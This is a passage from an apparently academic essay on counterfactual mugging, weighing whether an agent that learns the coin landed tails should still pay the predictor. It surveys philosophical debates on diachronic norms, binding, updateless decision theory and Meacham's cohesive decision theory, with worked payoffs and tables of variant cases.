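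Hedden considers a similar case, in which a racial bias makes someone forget inconvenient evidence. If the person still has the bias, Hedden thinks he is irrational for having it. If he has lost it, Hedden thinks his belief is unfortunate but not irrational, like that of someone whose bias kept him from going to the bookshops where he would have found the evidence. Carr does not think much depends on the word "irrational". She argues that if the man falls short of an ideal, and we can only see how by comparing him at different times, then there is a diachronic norm. One example would be enough to refute her opponents, because they claim that there are no diachronic norms.

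Even if Carr is right, her argument doesn't show that anyone should pay the predictor. The norm she defends in most detail is that people should change their beliefs only by updating on new evidence. An agent that becomes certain of tails on hearing the request, and stays certain, satisfies this norm whether it pays or refuses. Carr's examples would remove a general objection to norms across time, but a defence of paying that appeals to an earlier self would still need a specific norm about action.

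Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, is willing to grant that your mental states at a time settle what attitudes you ought to have at that time, but he denies that all norms are therefore synchronic. That inference makes the same kind of mistake as Zeno's argument that an arrow never moves because it does not move at any instant. Some requirements, like a policeman's order not to move, apply only to intervals. On Podgorski's view, diachronic norms govern processes such as reasoning, in which earlier mental states cause later ones.

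In one of his examples, Minnie is a habitual liar who is too superstitious to break a promise made on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to your party. You start to form a belief about whether she will come, but you forget the date at the moment you finish forming it. The evidence you have at that moment suggests that she will stay away. Podgorski thinks it is still rational to form the belief that she will come, because you responded to the evidence you had while reasoning.

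Podgorski also imagines someone who reasons from a piece of evidence to a new belief, and compares her with two other people. Lightning strikes the first halfway through the same reasoning and wipes it out. Lightning puts the second person's brain into exactly that halfway state, and she goes on to form the belief. Together, the first person's slices before the lightning and the second person's slices after it match those of the person who reasoned without interruption. Yet neither of them formed a belief in response to the evidence, so Podgorski concludes that the slices leave out something relevant to rationality.

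Both examples make it plausible that we should assess reasoning as it unfolds. But the agent in the mugging knows throughout its deliberation that the coin landed tails, so a norm of responding to the evidence one has while reasoning doesn't help the case for paying. A defence of paying depends on an earlier self if it appeals to the agent's state before the agent learned the result. Assessing the few seconds of deliberation together is not enough, since everyone takes some time to decide.

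### When slices and people ought to cohere

Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, take a position between the two sides. They start from an example by David Christensen, in which he thinks the chance of rain is 25% and his wife thinks it is 50%. A bookie makes a separate bet with each of them. If it rains, the husband loses $3 and the wife wins $2. If it stays dry, the husband wins $1 and the wife loses $2. Each spouse considers their own bet fair, but together they lose $1 whatever the weather. Christensen thinks the couple need not agree about rain, and concludes that sure losses don't show that one person's beliefs at different times must agree either.

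Easwaran and Stern think there is rational pressure for a collection of time slices, whether of one person or several, to cohere when the slices share a value and can coordinate in pursuing it. If a couple are buying dinner together, and she buys food for a picnic while he buys food for a roast by the fire, they have made a mistake they could have avoided by talking. Two congressmen of the same party ought to coordinate their bets on the stock market, but if a billionaire shares their aims and the law forbids him to discuss strategy with them, a bad joint result is nobody's failure of rationality. One person's slices usually share values and can coordinate through memory and intention, but they may not after a sudden conversion or a night of heavy drinking.

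This account allows for diachronic norms without giving special authority to one's own past, since the same conditions apply between people. Any pressure to follow an earlier self would also depend on whether the two selves could coordinate, which is doubtful when the earlier self had never heard of the deal. Easwaran and Stern leave open what "could" means here. The later self may have been unable to coordinate alone even though the two selves together could have done so, for example by adopting a general rule in advance.

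They also point out that some arguments for conditionalization show only that a person should plan to conditionalize, not that the later self must carry out the plan. Refusers can likewise grant that an agent who knew of the deal should have planned to pay.

### A less informed viewpoint need not be an earlier one

An agent who has been asked to pay can still work out the probability of one half for tails, without relying on an earlier self. Let *K* be what the agent knows about the deal, leaving out the coin's result and the request that revealed it. Then *P*(tails | *K*) = ½, while *P*(tails | *K* and the request) = 1. Under Hedden's rule, the agent's belief in tails should match its total evidence, so the probability should be 1, and an agent who accepts the rule and chooses acts by those beliefs will refuse to pay. A defender of paying could agree about the belief but hold that the choice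 should be based on *P*(tails | *K*), a claim that may be wrong but involves no reference to an earlier time.

In other cases, being less informed is clearly different from being earlier. In Shangri La, the traveller knows less later than at the start. A judge who has heard an inadmissible confession must decide the case on the remaining evidence. If she heard the confession first, she never knew the remaining evidence without also knowing about the confession, but she can still ask what that evidence alone supports.

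The two viewpoints can also give different advice. Suppose that before the toss the agent believed, for no good reason, that the coin had only a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. It has since corrected the mistake. By its earlier probabilities, the policy of paying was worth

0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90,

so an agent that defers to its actual earlier self should refuse. If it instead sets the result aside and asks what the rest of its present evidence supports, it gets one half and the familiar $4,950. A defence that recommends paying here cannot be relying on what the agent used to believe.

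### Six variants

The following variants of counterfactual mugging each change something that a defence of paying might rely on. The amounts and the predictor's honesty stay the same, and the agent has learned that the result was tails. The variants adapt other writers' cases or stipulations.

1. An agent born into the problem. The predictor tosses the coin and only then creates the agent, which knows about the deal from its first moment. After tails, the predictor asks it for $100. After heads, the predictor would have created the same agent and given it $10,000 if it was one that would pay after tails. Nesov's agent had not heard of the deal before the toss, but it existed, so one can ask what it would have agreed to. This agent has no earlier self, and the variant isolates what an actual past contributes.

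2. A real vow and a false memory. Two agents are in exactly the same present state, and both seem to remember vowing to pay if a predictor ever made this request. One of them did vow. Someone implanted the memory in the other. Both know that half of such memories are implants, so neither knows which kind it has. Carr discusses a similar pair, one with mostly true beliefs about her past and one with a brain implant that scrambles her memories. Because the agents differ only in their histories, any difference in what they ought to do must come from the past itself.

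3. Two people with shared values. Ann and Bea have a joint bank account, and each cares only about the total. After tails, the predictor asks Ann for $100. After heads, it would have given Bea $10,000 if and only if Ann would have paid after tails. Before the toss, Ann's policy of paying is worth $4,950 to the pair. This adapts Christensen's couple to the mugging and isolates whether the person who pays has to be the person who would have benefited. As Easwaran and Stern's account suggests, it may matter whether Ann and Bea could have discussed the deal beforehand, so one can state the case either way.

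4. An agent that gives the unrealised branch no weight. Nesov already stipulates that you don't care about any branches of reality in which the coin landed differently. This agent goes further and, once it knows the result, is indifferent to what it would have received after heads. If an agent gives the heads branch a weight of *w* in its choice and the tails branch 1 − *w*, paying is worth $10,000*w* − $100(1 − *w*), which is positive when *w* is greater than 1/101. A weight of about 1% is enough, but this agent's weight is zero. The variant isolates whether a reason to pay has to come from something the agent cares about, or applies to it whatever it cares about.

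5. A predictor that read an old record. The predictor never examines the agent's present reasoning. It relies on a ten-year-old record of how the agent used to think, and since then the agent has come to think about such choices in a new way, for reasons that the record does not reveal. The model is Soares and Fallenstein's blackmailer with his stolen source code, except that here the agent's reasoning no longer matches the copy. Whether the agent would have received $10,000 after heads depends on its former self, and its present choice is neither a cause of the prediction nor good evidence about it. The variant isolates the link between choice and prediction.

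6. A digit of pi instead of a coin. The predictor picks a distant digit of pi without first checking what it is. An odd digit counts as tails and an even digit as heads. The agent has no idea which it is until the predictor works out the digit, announces that it is odd and asks for $100. As with the coin tossed a thousand years from now, it is enough that the agent cannot tell the result in advance. But a coin that landed tails could have landed heads, whereas a digit of pi that is odd could not have been even. The variant isolates whether the heads branch has to be a real possibility. It also raises a problem about the prior. As Carr notes in another context, the standard axioms of probability require an agent to be certain of every necessary truth. An ideal prior would therefore give tails a probability of 1 before any evidence came in, and the agent can assign one half only from the viewpoint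 of someone who has not done the calculation.

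## Judging defences that appeal to an earlier self

When the predictor asks for $100, an agent can look to its past for a reason to pay. It may have planned to pay, or it may think it would have planned to if it had known of the deal. Both reasons rely on the judgment of an earlier self that did not know how the coin would land. Defenders of paying have to explain why the agent should still follow that judgment once it knows the result.

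### Plans, consistency and self-modification

The most familiar explanation is that rational people carry out their plans. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute agent settles on the best overall plan and then follows it, even when it would act differently if it were choosing afresh. Michael Bratman and David Gauthier defended related views, on which an earlier plan or intention can help to make a later act rational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, notes that these proposals require more than an ordinary decision rule does, such as willpower, foresight or an earlier commitment. Nesov's agent never planned anything, so these proposals give it no reason to pay.

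Even for an agent that planned to pay, the defence needs a demanding version of the rule that you should keep your plans. Suppose you should keep a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Parfit's hitchhiker should then pay the driver, because without the plan he would have died in the desert. But if an agent planned for the mugging and the coin landed tails, keeping the plan leaves it $100 worse off than if it had never made one. The rule supports paying only if it requires you to keep any plan that was best when you made it, even after the plan has turned out badly.

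Other defenders appeal to dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each point, it does what it earlier judged it should do on reaching that point. Such an agent can still change course when it learns something. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, gives the example of someone who sets out for a grocery shop, learns that it is closed and goes home. This is consistent because they never thought they should keep going if the shop was closed. In the mugging, by contrast, a CDT agent judges before the toss that its later self should pay after tails. It then refuses when the coin lands tails, although it has learned nothing that it didn't allow for in its earlier judgement.

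Nesov's agent had not heard of the deal, so its refusal does not contradict any earlier judgement. A defender of paying therefore has to appeal to what the agent would have judged or committed to. Julian Stastny's *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* defines updatelessness in this way, as choosing the action you would have wanted to commit to before you learned everything you know now.

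Stastny also describes how an agent could come to act like this without first giving up its old decision theory. Let X be an updateful theory, such as CDT or EDT. An agent that follows X notices that it may face problems in which it would do better, by X's own standard, if it had committed in advance. It can't foresee all of these problems, so at the earliest opportunity it makes one general commitment to act in each later problem as it would have wanted to commit to acting if it had known about the problem at the time. The resulting agent is called Son of X.

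Son of CDT pays the predictor because later predictions would take its commitment into account, which made committing a good act by CDT's standard. The date of the commitment therefore matters. Stastny says that becoming Son of X does not justify paying if the predictor approaches you before you become Son of X. The date also determines what the agent treats as uncertain. It can pay in a mugging that depends on a digit of pi it did not yet know when it committed, but the commitment gives it no reason to ignore a digit it already knew.

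### What binding is worth before the toss

Suppose the agent hears of the deal a day before the toss and can sign Nesov's contract, which imposes a $1,000 penalty for refusing to pay the predictor. Even a CDT agent that signs will pay after tails, and a $101 penalty would be enough. If signing costs nothing, the contract raises the agent's expected payoff from $0 to $4,950, because the predictor foresees the payment.

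The agent should therefore be willing to spend up to $4,950 on binding itself. If a lawyer charges $4,900 to draw up the contract, the agent loses $5,000 on tails and gains $5,100 on heads, which is still an expected gain of $50. When it pays the predictor, it has an ordinary reason to do so, since refusing would cost more, but it has this reason only because of the contract.

The earlier self could also make the gain certain by betting on the predictor's coin. In an example not drawn from the literature, a bookmaker offers the agent a fair bet before the toss. The agent wins $5,050 on tails and loses $5,050 on heads.

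| What the agent does | Total after tails | Total after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pays when asked, no bet | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pays when asked, with the bet | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Refuses when asked, with the bet | $5,050 | −$5,050 |

An agent that takes the bet and pays when asked gains $4,950 however the coin lands. Even someone who hates risk would want to be this agent. But the bet doesn't make paying the better act after tails, because by then the agent has won its $5,050 and would keep all of it by refusing.

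The bet also requires an earlier self to place it before the toss. At that point, an agent can give up some of what it would gain after heads in return for money after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent has no possible gain from heads left to trade, and no bookmaker who knows the result will accept an even-odds bet on tails. Nesov's agent learned of the deal and the result together, so it never had the chance to place this bet.

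### Demski and Leong on the agent that made no commitment

In an exchange with Demski, Chris Leong asked why an agent should pay if it never committed itself to paying. He compared the mugging with Newcomb's problem, where you want to have been committed to taking one box, and if you take just one, you find that you were. But in the mugging, once the coin has landed tails, you want not to have been committed to paying, and if you refuse, you find that you weren't.

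Demski argues that when people ask which decision rule is best, they are partly working out how they want to choose in future. They should therefore compare rules by the payoff they can expect from adopting each one now, and by this standard paying the predictor is a better rule than refusing. He rejects the alternative of comparing rules by their expected value in each future situation, as judged in that situation. An EDT agent that used this test would conclude that it should follow EDT. Demski objects that this is circular and that a similar argument could justify any rule. He adds that an agent that has adopted the better rule won't switch back when the predictor asks for the money, because paying is then the best act by its own rule.

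Leong thought that Demski's argument was the circular one. Paying does better on average, but the average includes the heads branch, which the agent knows did not happen, and they were arguing about whether that branch should count. Demski replied that his argument depends on the fact that we are thinking about the mugging before we meet it, when both results are still possible. Leong accepted that it makes sense to commit to paying in future muggings, but he wanted a reason to pay for an agent whose mugging had already begun and which had had no time to commit.

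Demski doubted that we can learn much from considering an agent in such isolation. Evolution or a designer produced it, and it must have learned enough about the world to be confident that it faces a real predictor. He saw no sharp line between this preparation and thinking ahead. He granted that an agent with no relevant experience could reasonably do anything, including refuse. If an agent refused its first few muggings and then started paying, he would say it had made a few mistakes before learning better. He thought it clear only that an agent should not keep refusing forever.

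This concedes much of what Leong wanted. Demski's argument gives people who read about the mugging today a good reason to become payers. It does not identify a mistake in an agent that has never considered such cases, faces exactly one, and refuses. Leong also raised the stakes. Suppose the predictor wants to cut off your hand, and would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way. You would have committed yourself to this deal, but you didn't, and Leong asked why the commitment you never made should matter now. (He did come to think that agents should choose updatelessly, but for a different reason.)

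### Whether the designer's reason is the agent's

A related argument puts a designer in the place of the earlier self. If you were programming an AI that might meet the predictor, you would make it pay. If you built a thousand AIs that pay, each facing its own coin toss, you could expect them to gain about $4.95 million in total.

You would have a good reason to build payers because you collect the winnings of all thousand agents. An agent whose coin landed tails receives nothing from those whose coins landed heads, though if it cared about their winnings, it would have its own reason to want more payers in the world. You also choose before the coins land. Even with one agent and one coin, you would expect $4,950 from a payer before the toss, but after tails you would want to reprogram it to refuse.

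Demski accepted a version of this point. A designer who knew the coin had landed tails, and who wanted the agent to do well, would not build it to pay in that mugging. A designer's advice therefore depends on when they give it. An agent that doubts whether its less informed earlier self should decide what it does now can have the same doubt about a less informed designer.

A designer may also have good reason to build an agent with a defect. If a predictor rewarded agents for overestimating their height, a designer might well install that belief, but it would still be false. Demski replies to this kind of objection that beliefs are meant to be true, whereas a decision procedure is meant to get good results. But the results of paying are good when judged before the toss and bad when judged after it, so the reply doesn't settle which judgement the agent should act on.

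A designer could avoid the difficulty by making the agent want, above all, to act on the policy that had the highest expected payoff before the toss. The agent would then have a reason to pay the $100, because paying would get it what it wants. An agent that acquired the same desire by accident would have the same reason, so the reason comes from the agent's present state. An agent that only wants money doesn't have this reason just because a designer would have preferred it to want something else.

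### Whether refusers need an excuse

The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defend agents that do badly because they cannot bind themselves. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve at ever shorter intervals. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave Eden, which is a loss of 10. Taking one more piece cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so Eve does better by taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. She takes them all and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece. If she could bind herself to stop after the hundredth, she would get nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

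Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve lacks a very useful ability, but that this is no defect in her rationality. Meacham states the idea behind their conclusion as the Binding Principle. If a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Refusers could use this principle to defend not paying in the mugging. A CDT agent that could bind itself before the toss would do so, for an expected gain of $4,950. It misses out on this gain only when it cannot bind itself, so by this principle the loss does not count against CDT.

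Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself has extra options, and so faces a different problem. Eve's defenders say that she would have been all right if she could have bound herself. On Meacham's view, she would then have been in a different situation from the one we are using to judge the theory.

He compares it with a defence of CDT in a case where Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in and is waiting for him there. As soon as the man settles on one city, CDT favours the other. Some defenders of CDT have noted that this instability tends to go away if the man can let a random device choose. But this defence works only by changing the case, because if Death cannot predict the device, the man has a 50% chance of surviving, whereas in the original story he had almost none.

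Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. The principle doesn't help CDT, because people who follow the rule of doing whatever they would have bound themselves to do avoid such results without binding.

He also distinguishes two things people might mean by binding. An agent may have an extra option that takes it straight to the outcome of a chosen plan, or it may have the willpower to do what it planned. Willpower alone doesn't help an agent that follows CDT, because if it plans to pay and then pays even though refusing carries no penalty, it is no longer following CDT.

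Meacham's criticism removes an excuse that refusers may not need. Eve would prefer a different outcome at every point in her story, but Nesov's refuser has no regrets after tails, because it ends up with $0 and paying would have left it with −$100. Asking what excuses the refusal already assumes that the refuser should have paid.

### Time slices as separate agents

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that even a result like Eve's need not involve any irrationality. The thesis's chapter "Options and Diachronic Tragedy" discusses people who carry out a series of acts although, at every point, they would prefer another series they could have carried out. In one case, from Derek Parfit, a left-wing Russian nobleman of twenty will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a contract now that gives $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. He knows that by sixty he will be right-wing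 and able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age, he prefers to make the donation available to him, whatever he does at the other age. But the donations cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

Some philosophers think that preferences with such effects must be irrational, because whatever a person with them does, he will either perform an act he ought not to perform or complete a series he ought not to complete. Hedden replies that "ought" does not apply to the series, because you rationally ought to do something only if you can do it, and believe you can, given your present state of mind. A hiker who doubts that she can cross a swollen creek is not irrational to turn back, even if she would have made it across. Hedden concludes that your options at any time are only the decisions you can make at that time. If the nobleman at twenty thinks he has no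 control over what he will do at sixty, his decisions at the two ages may both be rational, like those of two prisoners who each defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

Counterfactual mugging is not a tragedy in Hedden's sense, because an agent that refuses after tails would not then prefer to have paid. Adding to the story can make it one. Suppose the agent spends $1 on Nesov's contract, mistakenly believing that nobody can cancel it. After tails, the other party offers to cancel it for $50. The agent accepts, because this is cheaper than paying the predictor $100, and then refuses to pay the predictor. It has lost $51. If the coin had landed heads, it would have lost $1, because the predictor would have foreseen the cancellation and paid it nothing. If it had never signed, it would have lost nothing in either case. On Hedden's view, the agent need not have made any irrational decision. It signed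 because it falsely believed it could bind itself, and it cancelled because that was then its best option.

Hedden's argument weakens the case for requiring dynamic consistency, because that requirement concerns how choices at different times fit together. The argument is less effective against a defender who agrees that the agent's only options now are deciding to pay and deciding to refuse. That defender can still claim the agent should rank these decisions using probabilities that ignore the coin's result.

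Anthony DiGiovanni, a sceptic about updateless decision theory, applies time-slice rationality to intentions. On his account, you before the toss and you after it are two decision-makers who mostly share values but have different evidence. If the earlier one can make the later one pay, it ought to. But merely intending that your later self will pay doesn't make that self pay, and it doesn't oblige that self to pay any more than declaring your support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it.

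DiGiovanni grants that we often get our future selves to do things they might not want to do. If you work up the willpower to go to the gym, it may be easier to exercise than to go home once you are there. If you promise to keep a friend's secret, your conscience will probably make you not want to tell it. In both cases, the earlier self has affected what the later self wants. But he finds it hard to imagine preparing himself this way for transparent Newcomb, then seeing the money in both boxes and feeling worse about taking it all.

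He worries that people who form such intentions overestimate what the intentions achieve. In the mugging, an agent that sincerely intends to pay but would change its mind after tails will get nothing after heads, because an accurate predictor will foresee that it would refuse.

### Why not simply pay?

DiGiovanni quotes a question from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about Parfit's hitchhiker that challenges this view. While stranded in the desert, Carlsmith would want to set up even a drastic scheme to make himself pay the driver later, such as a bomb that blows off his arm in the city if he doesn't. If so, he wonders, why not skip the bomb and "just, you know, pay in the city?"

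The agent that hires the lawyer spends $4,900 to make sure that it will pay, and expects to gain $50. An agent that would pay without a contract expects to gain $4,950. People who approve of binding but not of paying call the expensive arrangement rational and the free one irrational, which seems strange when both agents hand over the $100 after tails.

DiGiovanni answers with another story. Your mother, who cares about your survival no less than you do, meets you and the driver once you have reached the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. To a time-slice theorist, asking why you don't just pay is like asking why she doesn't just burn the money. The story shows how little authority DiGiovanni gives to a person's earlier self. But DiGiovanni doesn't stipulate that the driver rescued you because he predicted that your mother would burn the $5. If he had rescued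 you for that reason, it would be less obvious that she should refuse.

Carlsmith's question also has less force in the mugging than in the hitchhiker case. The hitchhiker who simply pays is alive because he is the kind of person who pays. In the mugging, an agent that pays after tails has gained nothing from its disposition to pay. A bomb or a contract would give it a reason to pay by making refusal worse for it, but without one it has only the disposition. An agent choosing its dispositions before the toss should prefer the disposition to such a device, because the device uses resources and the disposition doesn't. But an agent that has neither when the coin lands tails still has no reason to pay.

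The feeling that we should stick to an earlier plan may have another source. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, argues that people deeply want to be able to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves. People need others to cooperate with them, and someone who seems fickle or makes bad bets looks like a poor partner.

Doody compares two game shows. In one, box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in box B. A moment later you come to prefer skiing, and you take box A. In the other show, one box contains a ranch holiday and the other a cruise, and you prefer the ranch. Because of a die roll, there is a five-in-six chance that the ranch is in box B, so you put the voucher there. You then learn that the ranch is in box A, and you take that box. You lose the voucher both times,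 but only the change of mind seems irrational. Doody's explanation is that you could have hidden your change of mind by taking box B. You could not have hidden your bad luck with the die, because the audience knew the odds and saw the result.

An agent that has told its friends it would pay the predictor will look unreliable if it refuses. If it minds this more than losing $100, it has a reason to pay that depends only on what it wants and believes now, although from outside it seems to be obeying a norm about keeping plans. Doody says that our concern for our own stories "simulates diachronic norms". He allows that high stakes can outweigh this concern, so someone who would give up $100 to seem reliable might still refuse to give up a hand. An agent that never made a plan can also refuse the predictor without spoiling its story.

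Doody's account has trouble with an asocial alien that has no desire for a flattering story, because its change of mind on the game show may still strike us as irrational. Doody thinks we should distrust this reaction, because we call people irrational partly to press them into being predictable, and we may be treating the alien as one of us. His explanation is partly speculative, and he doesn't claim that it rules out real norms across time. But if he is right, the feeling that one should keep to a plan is weak evidence for such norms.

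### The defences under different pasts

The two agents both seem to remember vowing to pay, but only one of them did. If people ought to keep their vows, only the agent that made the vow does wrong by refusing. This norm is diachronic because it treats the agents differently even though they are in the same present state. But neither agent can tell whether it made a vow, and each knows that half of such memories are implants. If breaking a real vow is as bad as losing *b* dollars, refusing has an expected loss of 0.5 × *b* dollars, so both agents should pay the $100 when *b* is more than 200.

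A norm that works in this way is synchronic, because it depends on what the agents now believe about their pasts. Doody distinguishes a norm of following through on the plans you made yesterday from a norm of following through on the plans you now believe you made. Agents who must decide based on what they know can use only the second. A defender of diachronic norms can still insist that one of these agents owes something the other doesn't, but neither agent could use that difference to decide.

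If the predictor relied on an old record of the agent, whether the agent pays depends on which theory it started from. Stastny imagines a predictor that made its prediction before you became Son of X and approaches you afterwards. Son of CDT refuses to pay, because becoming Son of CDT cannot have caused the prediction. Son of EDT may pay, because becoming Son of EDT was evidence about what the predictor had already predicted. Meacham finds a similar limit in Newcomb's problem. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, even a CDT agent that can bind itself will take both boxes.

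For a numerical example, suppose the record contains signs of how the agent's thinking would develop. The predictor expects payment from 60% of agents that later become payers, and from only 40% of those that don't. By EDT's standard, committing to pay is then worth

0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $950.

The commitment is worth −$50 by CDT's standard, because nothing the agent does now affects the record. But the old-record variant, as first described, leaves no such signs. The agent changed for reasons that don't show in the record, so the 20-point difference disappears and the commitment is worth about −$50 by EDT's standard too.

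| When the agent became Son of X | Son of CDT | Son of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before someone made the record, which shows the change | Pay | Pay |
| Afterwards, but the record contains good signs of the change | Refuse | Pay |
| Afterwards, and the record contains no signs of it | Refuse | Refuse |

So an agent that becomes Son of X commits to paying only in cases where X already expected to gain from the commitment, and it won't necessarily pay every time a predictor asks.

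An agent born into the problem has known about the deal and the result from its first moment, so it has no earlier self to appeal to. It has made no plan or judgement that refusing would contradict, and it had no chance to sign a contract or place a bet. Leong pointed out that an agent created after a mugging is set up may still have time to commit itself before it learns of the mugging, but this agent never had that time. Stastny says that the argument for becoming Son of X gives such an agent no reason to pay. DiGiovanni objects to appeals to updatelessness in cases where there was never an earlier self who would have wanted to bind the later one.

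If this agent had existed before the toss, it would have committed itself to pay, just as Nesov's agent would have. But if that hypothetical commitment gives an agent without a past a reason to pay, Nesov's agent doesn't need its past to have that reason either. The imagined earlier self is then only a way of describing a calculation that leaves out the coin's result. A defender has to explain why an agent that knows the result should act on that calculation, whether or not anyone ever made it.

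## Judging defences that appeal to a prior without an earlier self

An agent can decide without using the coin's result and without asking what it once planned or would have planned. It needs probabilities that don't take the result into account, and a rule for choosing by them. Meacham proposes such a rule, cohesive decision theory, in the paper where he rejects the Binding Principle. Most of what he says about it is in a long footnote.

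### Meacham's first formula

Meacham describes a decision problem by the agent's current credences (the probabilities it assigns), its utilities and the acts open to it. A comprehensive strategy picks one available act for every possible decision problem. One such strategy might include carrying an umbrella when rain seems likely, taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, and paying the predictor.

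Standard decision theory ranks acts. The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ *cr*(*w* : *a*) × *u*(*w*),

where the sum runs over the possibilities *w*, *cr* stands for the agent's current credences and *u* for its current utilities. The colon leaves open how the act bears on the outcome, so the formula covers both CDT and EDT.

Cohesive decision theory ranks comprehensive strategies instead, and it uses the agent's initial credences *ic* and initial utilities *iu*:

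CoEU(*CS*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *CS*) × *iu*(*w*).

*CS* is the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with a given strategy. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and takes the act that strategy prescribes for its current problem. This is the act it would have bound itself to if it could have. McAllister's formula for updateless decision theory has the same structure, with M in the role of *ic*. The colon can again be read causally or evidentially, and the two versions correspond closely to updateless CDT and updateless EDT.

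Unlike resolute choice, the theory requires no plan, willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, so it applies to Nesov's agent.

Meacham also denies that his theory ignores what the agent has learned. What a strategy requires depends on the agent's present credences. For example, the best strategy may be to pay if the agent is certain that the predictor is honest and the coin landed tails, and to refuse if the agent thinks the person asking is probably a fraud. What the agent has learned determines which part of the strategy applies, but it doesn't affect how the agent ranks the strategies.

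### A rule that depends only on the present

The formula for CoEU depends on the agent's past because it uses initial credences and utilities. Two agents in the same present state may have started with different credences, so paying can have the higher CoEU for one and refusing for the other. Using initial utilities also has odd results. If an agent's first utilities were those of an infant with no interest in money, paying and refusing have equal CoEU.

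Meacham gives a second formula that avoids both problems. It uses the agent's present utilities, and replaces its actual initial credences with what it now believes they might have been:

CoEU₂(*CS*) = Σᵢ *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) × [Σⱼ *ic*ᵢ(*w*ⱼ : *CS*) × *u*(*w*ⱼ)].

Each *ic*ᵢ is one hypothesis about the agent's initial credences, and *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) is the agent's present confidence in that hypothesis. The agent works out what a strategy is worth under each hypothesis and averages the results.

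Meacham points out that this formula's prescriptions, like those of CDT and EDT, depend only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts. If we vary the agent's past but hold its present state fixed, the verdict stays the same. A rule that recommends paying can therefore be synchronic in form, and time-slice theorists can't reject it just because it requires choices at different times to fit together.

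They might still object that the formula gives the agent's own past a special role. Whether this objection applies depends on what "initial credences" means. If *ic*ᵢ stands for credences that the agent may once have held, the formula violates Hedden's Impartiality, because beliefs about other people's first credences play no such role.

### The formulas applied to the mugging

Meacham doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, so the calculations that follow extend his formulas to it. Suppose first that the agent's initial credences gave heads and tails one half each, and that it valued money then as it does now. If two strategies differ only in whether the agent pays when the predictor asks, the historical formula gives the paying strategy a value $4,950 higher, so the agent should pay.

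The present-state formula allows for an agent that is unsure where it started. Let *q* be its credence that its initial credences left the coin open, at one half for each side. Otherwise, it thinks, they already held that the coin landed tails. Relative to refusing, paying is then worth

*q* × $4,950 + (1 − *q*) × (−$100) = $5,050*q* − $100,

which is positive when *q* is greater than 100/5,050, or about 0.02. An agent with a *q* of 0.1 values paying at $405.

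This *q* is easily confused with the agent's credence that the coin landed heads, which is zero throughout. An agent can be certain of tails and also fairly confident that it once had no idea how the coin would land. So under this formula, even someone who strongly suspects that the right starting point already includes the result will pay unless they are about 98% sure of it.

The same method applies to other starting points. Paying is worthwhile if the agent's average estimate of the initial probability of heads is above 1/101. The agent that once gave heads a chance of one in a thousand was well below this threshold. If it knows that this was its initial credence, it should refuse under the formula, even though it has since corrected the mistake.

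### Three readings of "initial credences"

Meacham considers taking "initial credences" literally, as the first credences the agent ever had. This reading makes him uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to use an agent's first credences rather than, say, its last. He finds something like the agent's ur-priors more attractive. These are the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Objective Bayesians hold that everyone has the same ur-priors, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ. Dennis Whitcomb suggested a related reading to him, in which the formula uses the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

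The readings disagree about the agent born into the problem. This agent's first credences already included the coin's result, so on the literal reading paying is worth −$100 under both formulas. Meacham discusses a similar variant of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's initial credences already include what is in the boxes. The agent takes both boxes and ends up poor, but Meacham doesn't count this against its decision rule, because the agent never expected to get rich by taking only one. Likewise, an agent born knowing the coin landed tails never expected to gain by paying.

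Ur-priors include no evidence, so they give each side of the coin a probability of one half, and the agent should pay. The ideal subject's verdict depends on how much of the agent's situation the subject shares. If the subject also begins life knowing the result, the agent should refuse. If the subject begins with no evidence, the agent should pay, but then this reading hardly differs from the ur-prior reading.

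If the predictor worked out the agent's response before creating the agent, the agent should refuse under the causal version of the theory, even with ur-priors, but should still pay under the evidential version. The reason for refusing is the same as under updateless CDT when the predictor used an old copy of the agent.

The two agents that seem to remember vowing to pay show how the formulas differ. Neither formula includes vows, so a real vow matters only if it goes with different initial credences. Suppose the agent with the false memory was created after the toss, already knowing the result, so its initial credences do differ. On a literal reading of the historical formula, the agent that really vowed should pay and the other should refuse. But neither agent can tell which one it is, and each thinks the two possibilities equally likely. In the present-state formula, *q* is 0.5 for both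 agents, so paying is worth $2,425 and both should pay. With ur-priors, the agents' origins make no difference, and both should pay.

The case of Ann and Bea, who share a bank account, raises no difficulty as long as Ann's initial credences left open how the coin landed. Ann cares about the total in the account, so the strategy of paying is worth $4,950 to her even though Bea would have received the reward. It doesn't matter whether they could have discussed the deal beforehand.

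| Variant | Literal first credences | Ur-priors | Ideal subject's credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born into the problem | Refuse | Pay | Pay if the subject starts without the result |
| Real vow and false memory | Historical formula: only the real vower pays. Present-state formula: both pay | Both pay | Both pay if the subject starts without the result |
| Ann and Bea | Pay | Pay | Pay if the subject starts without the result |

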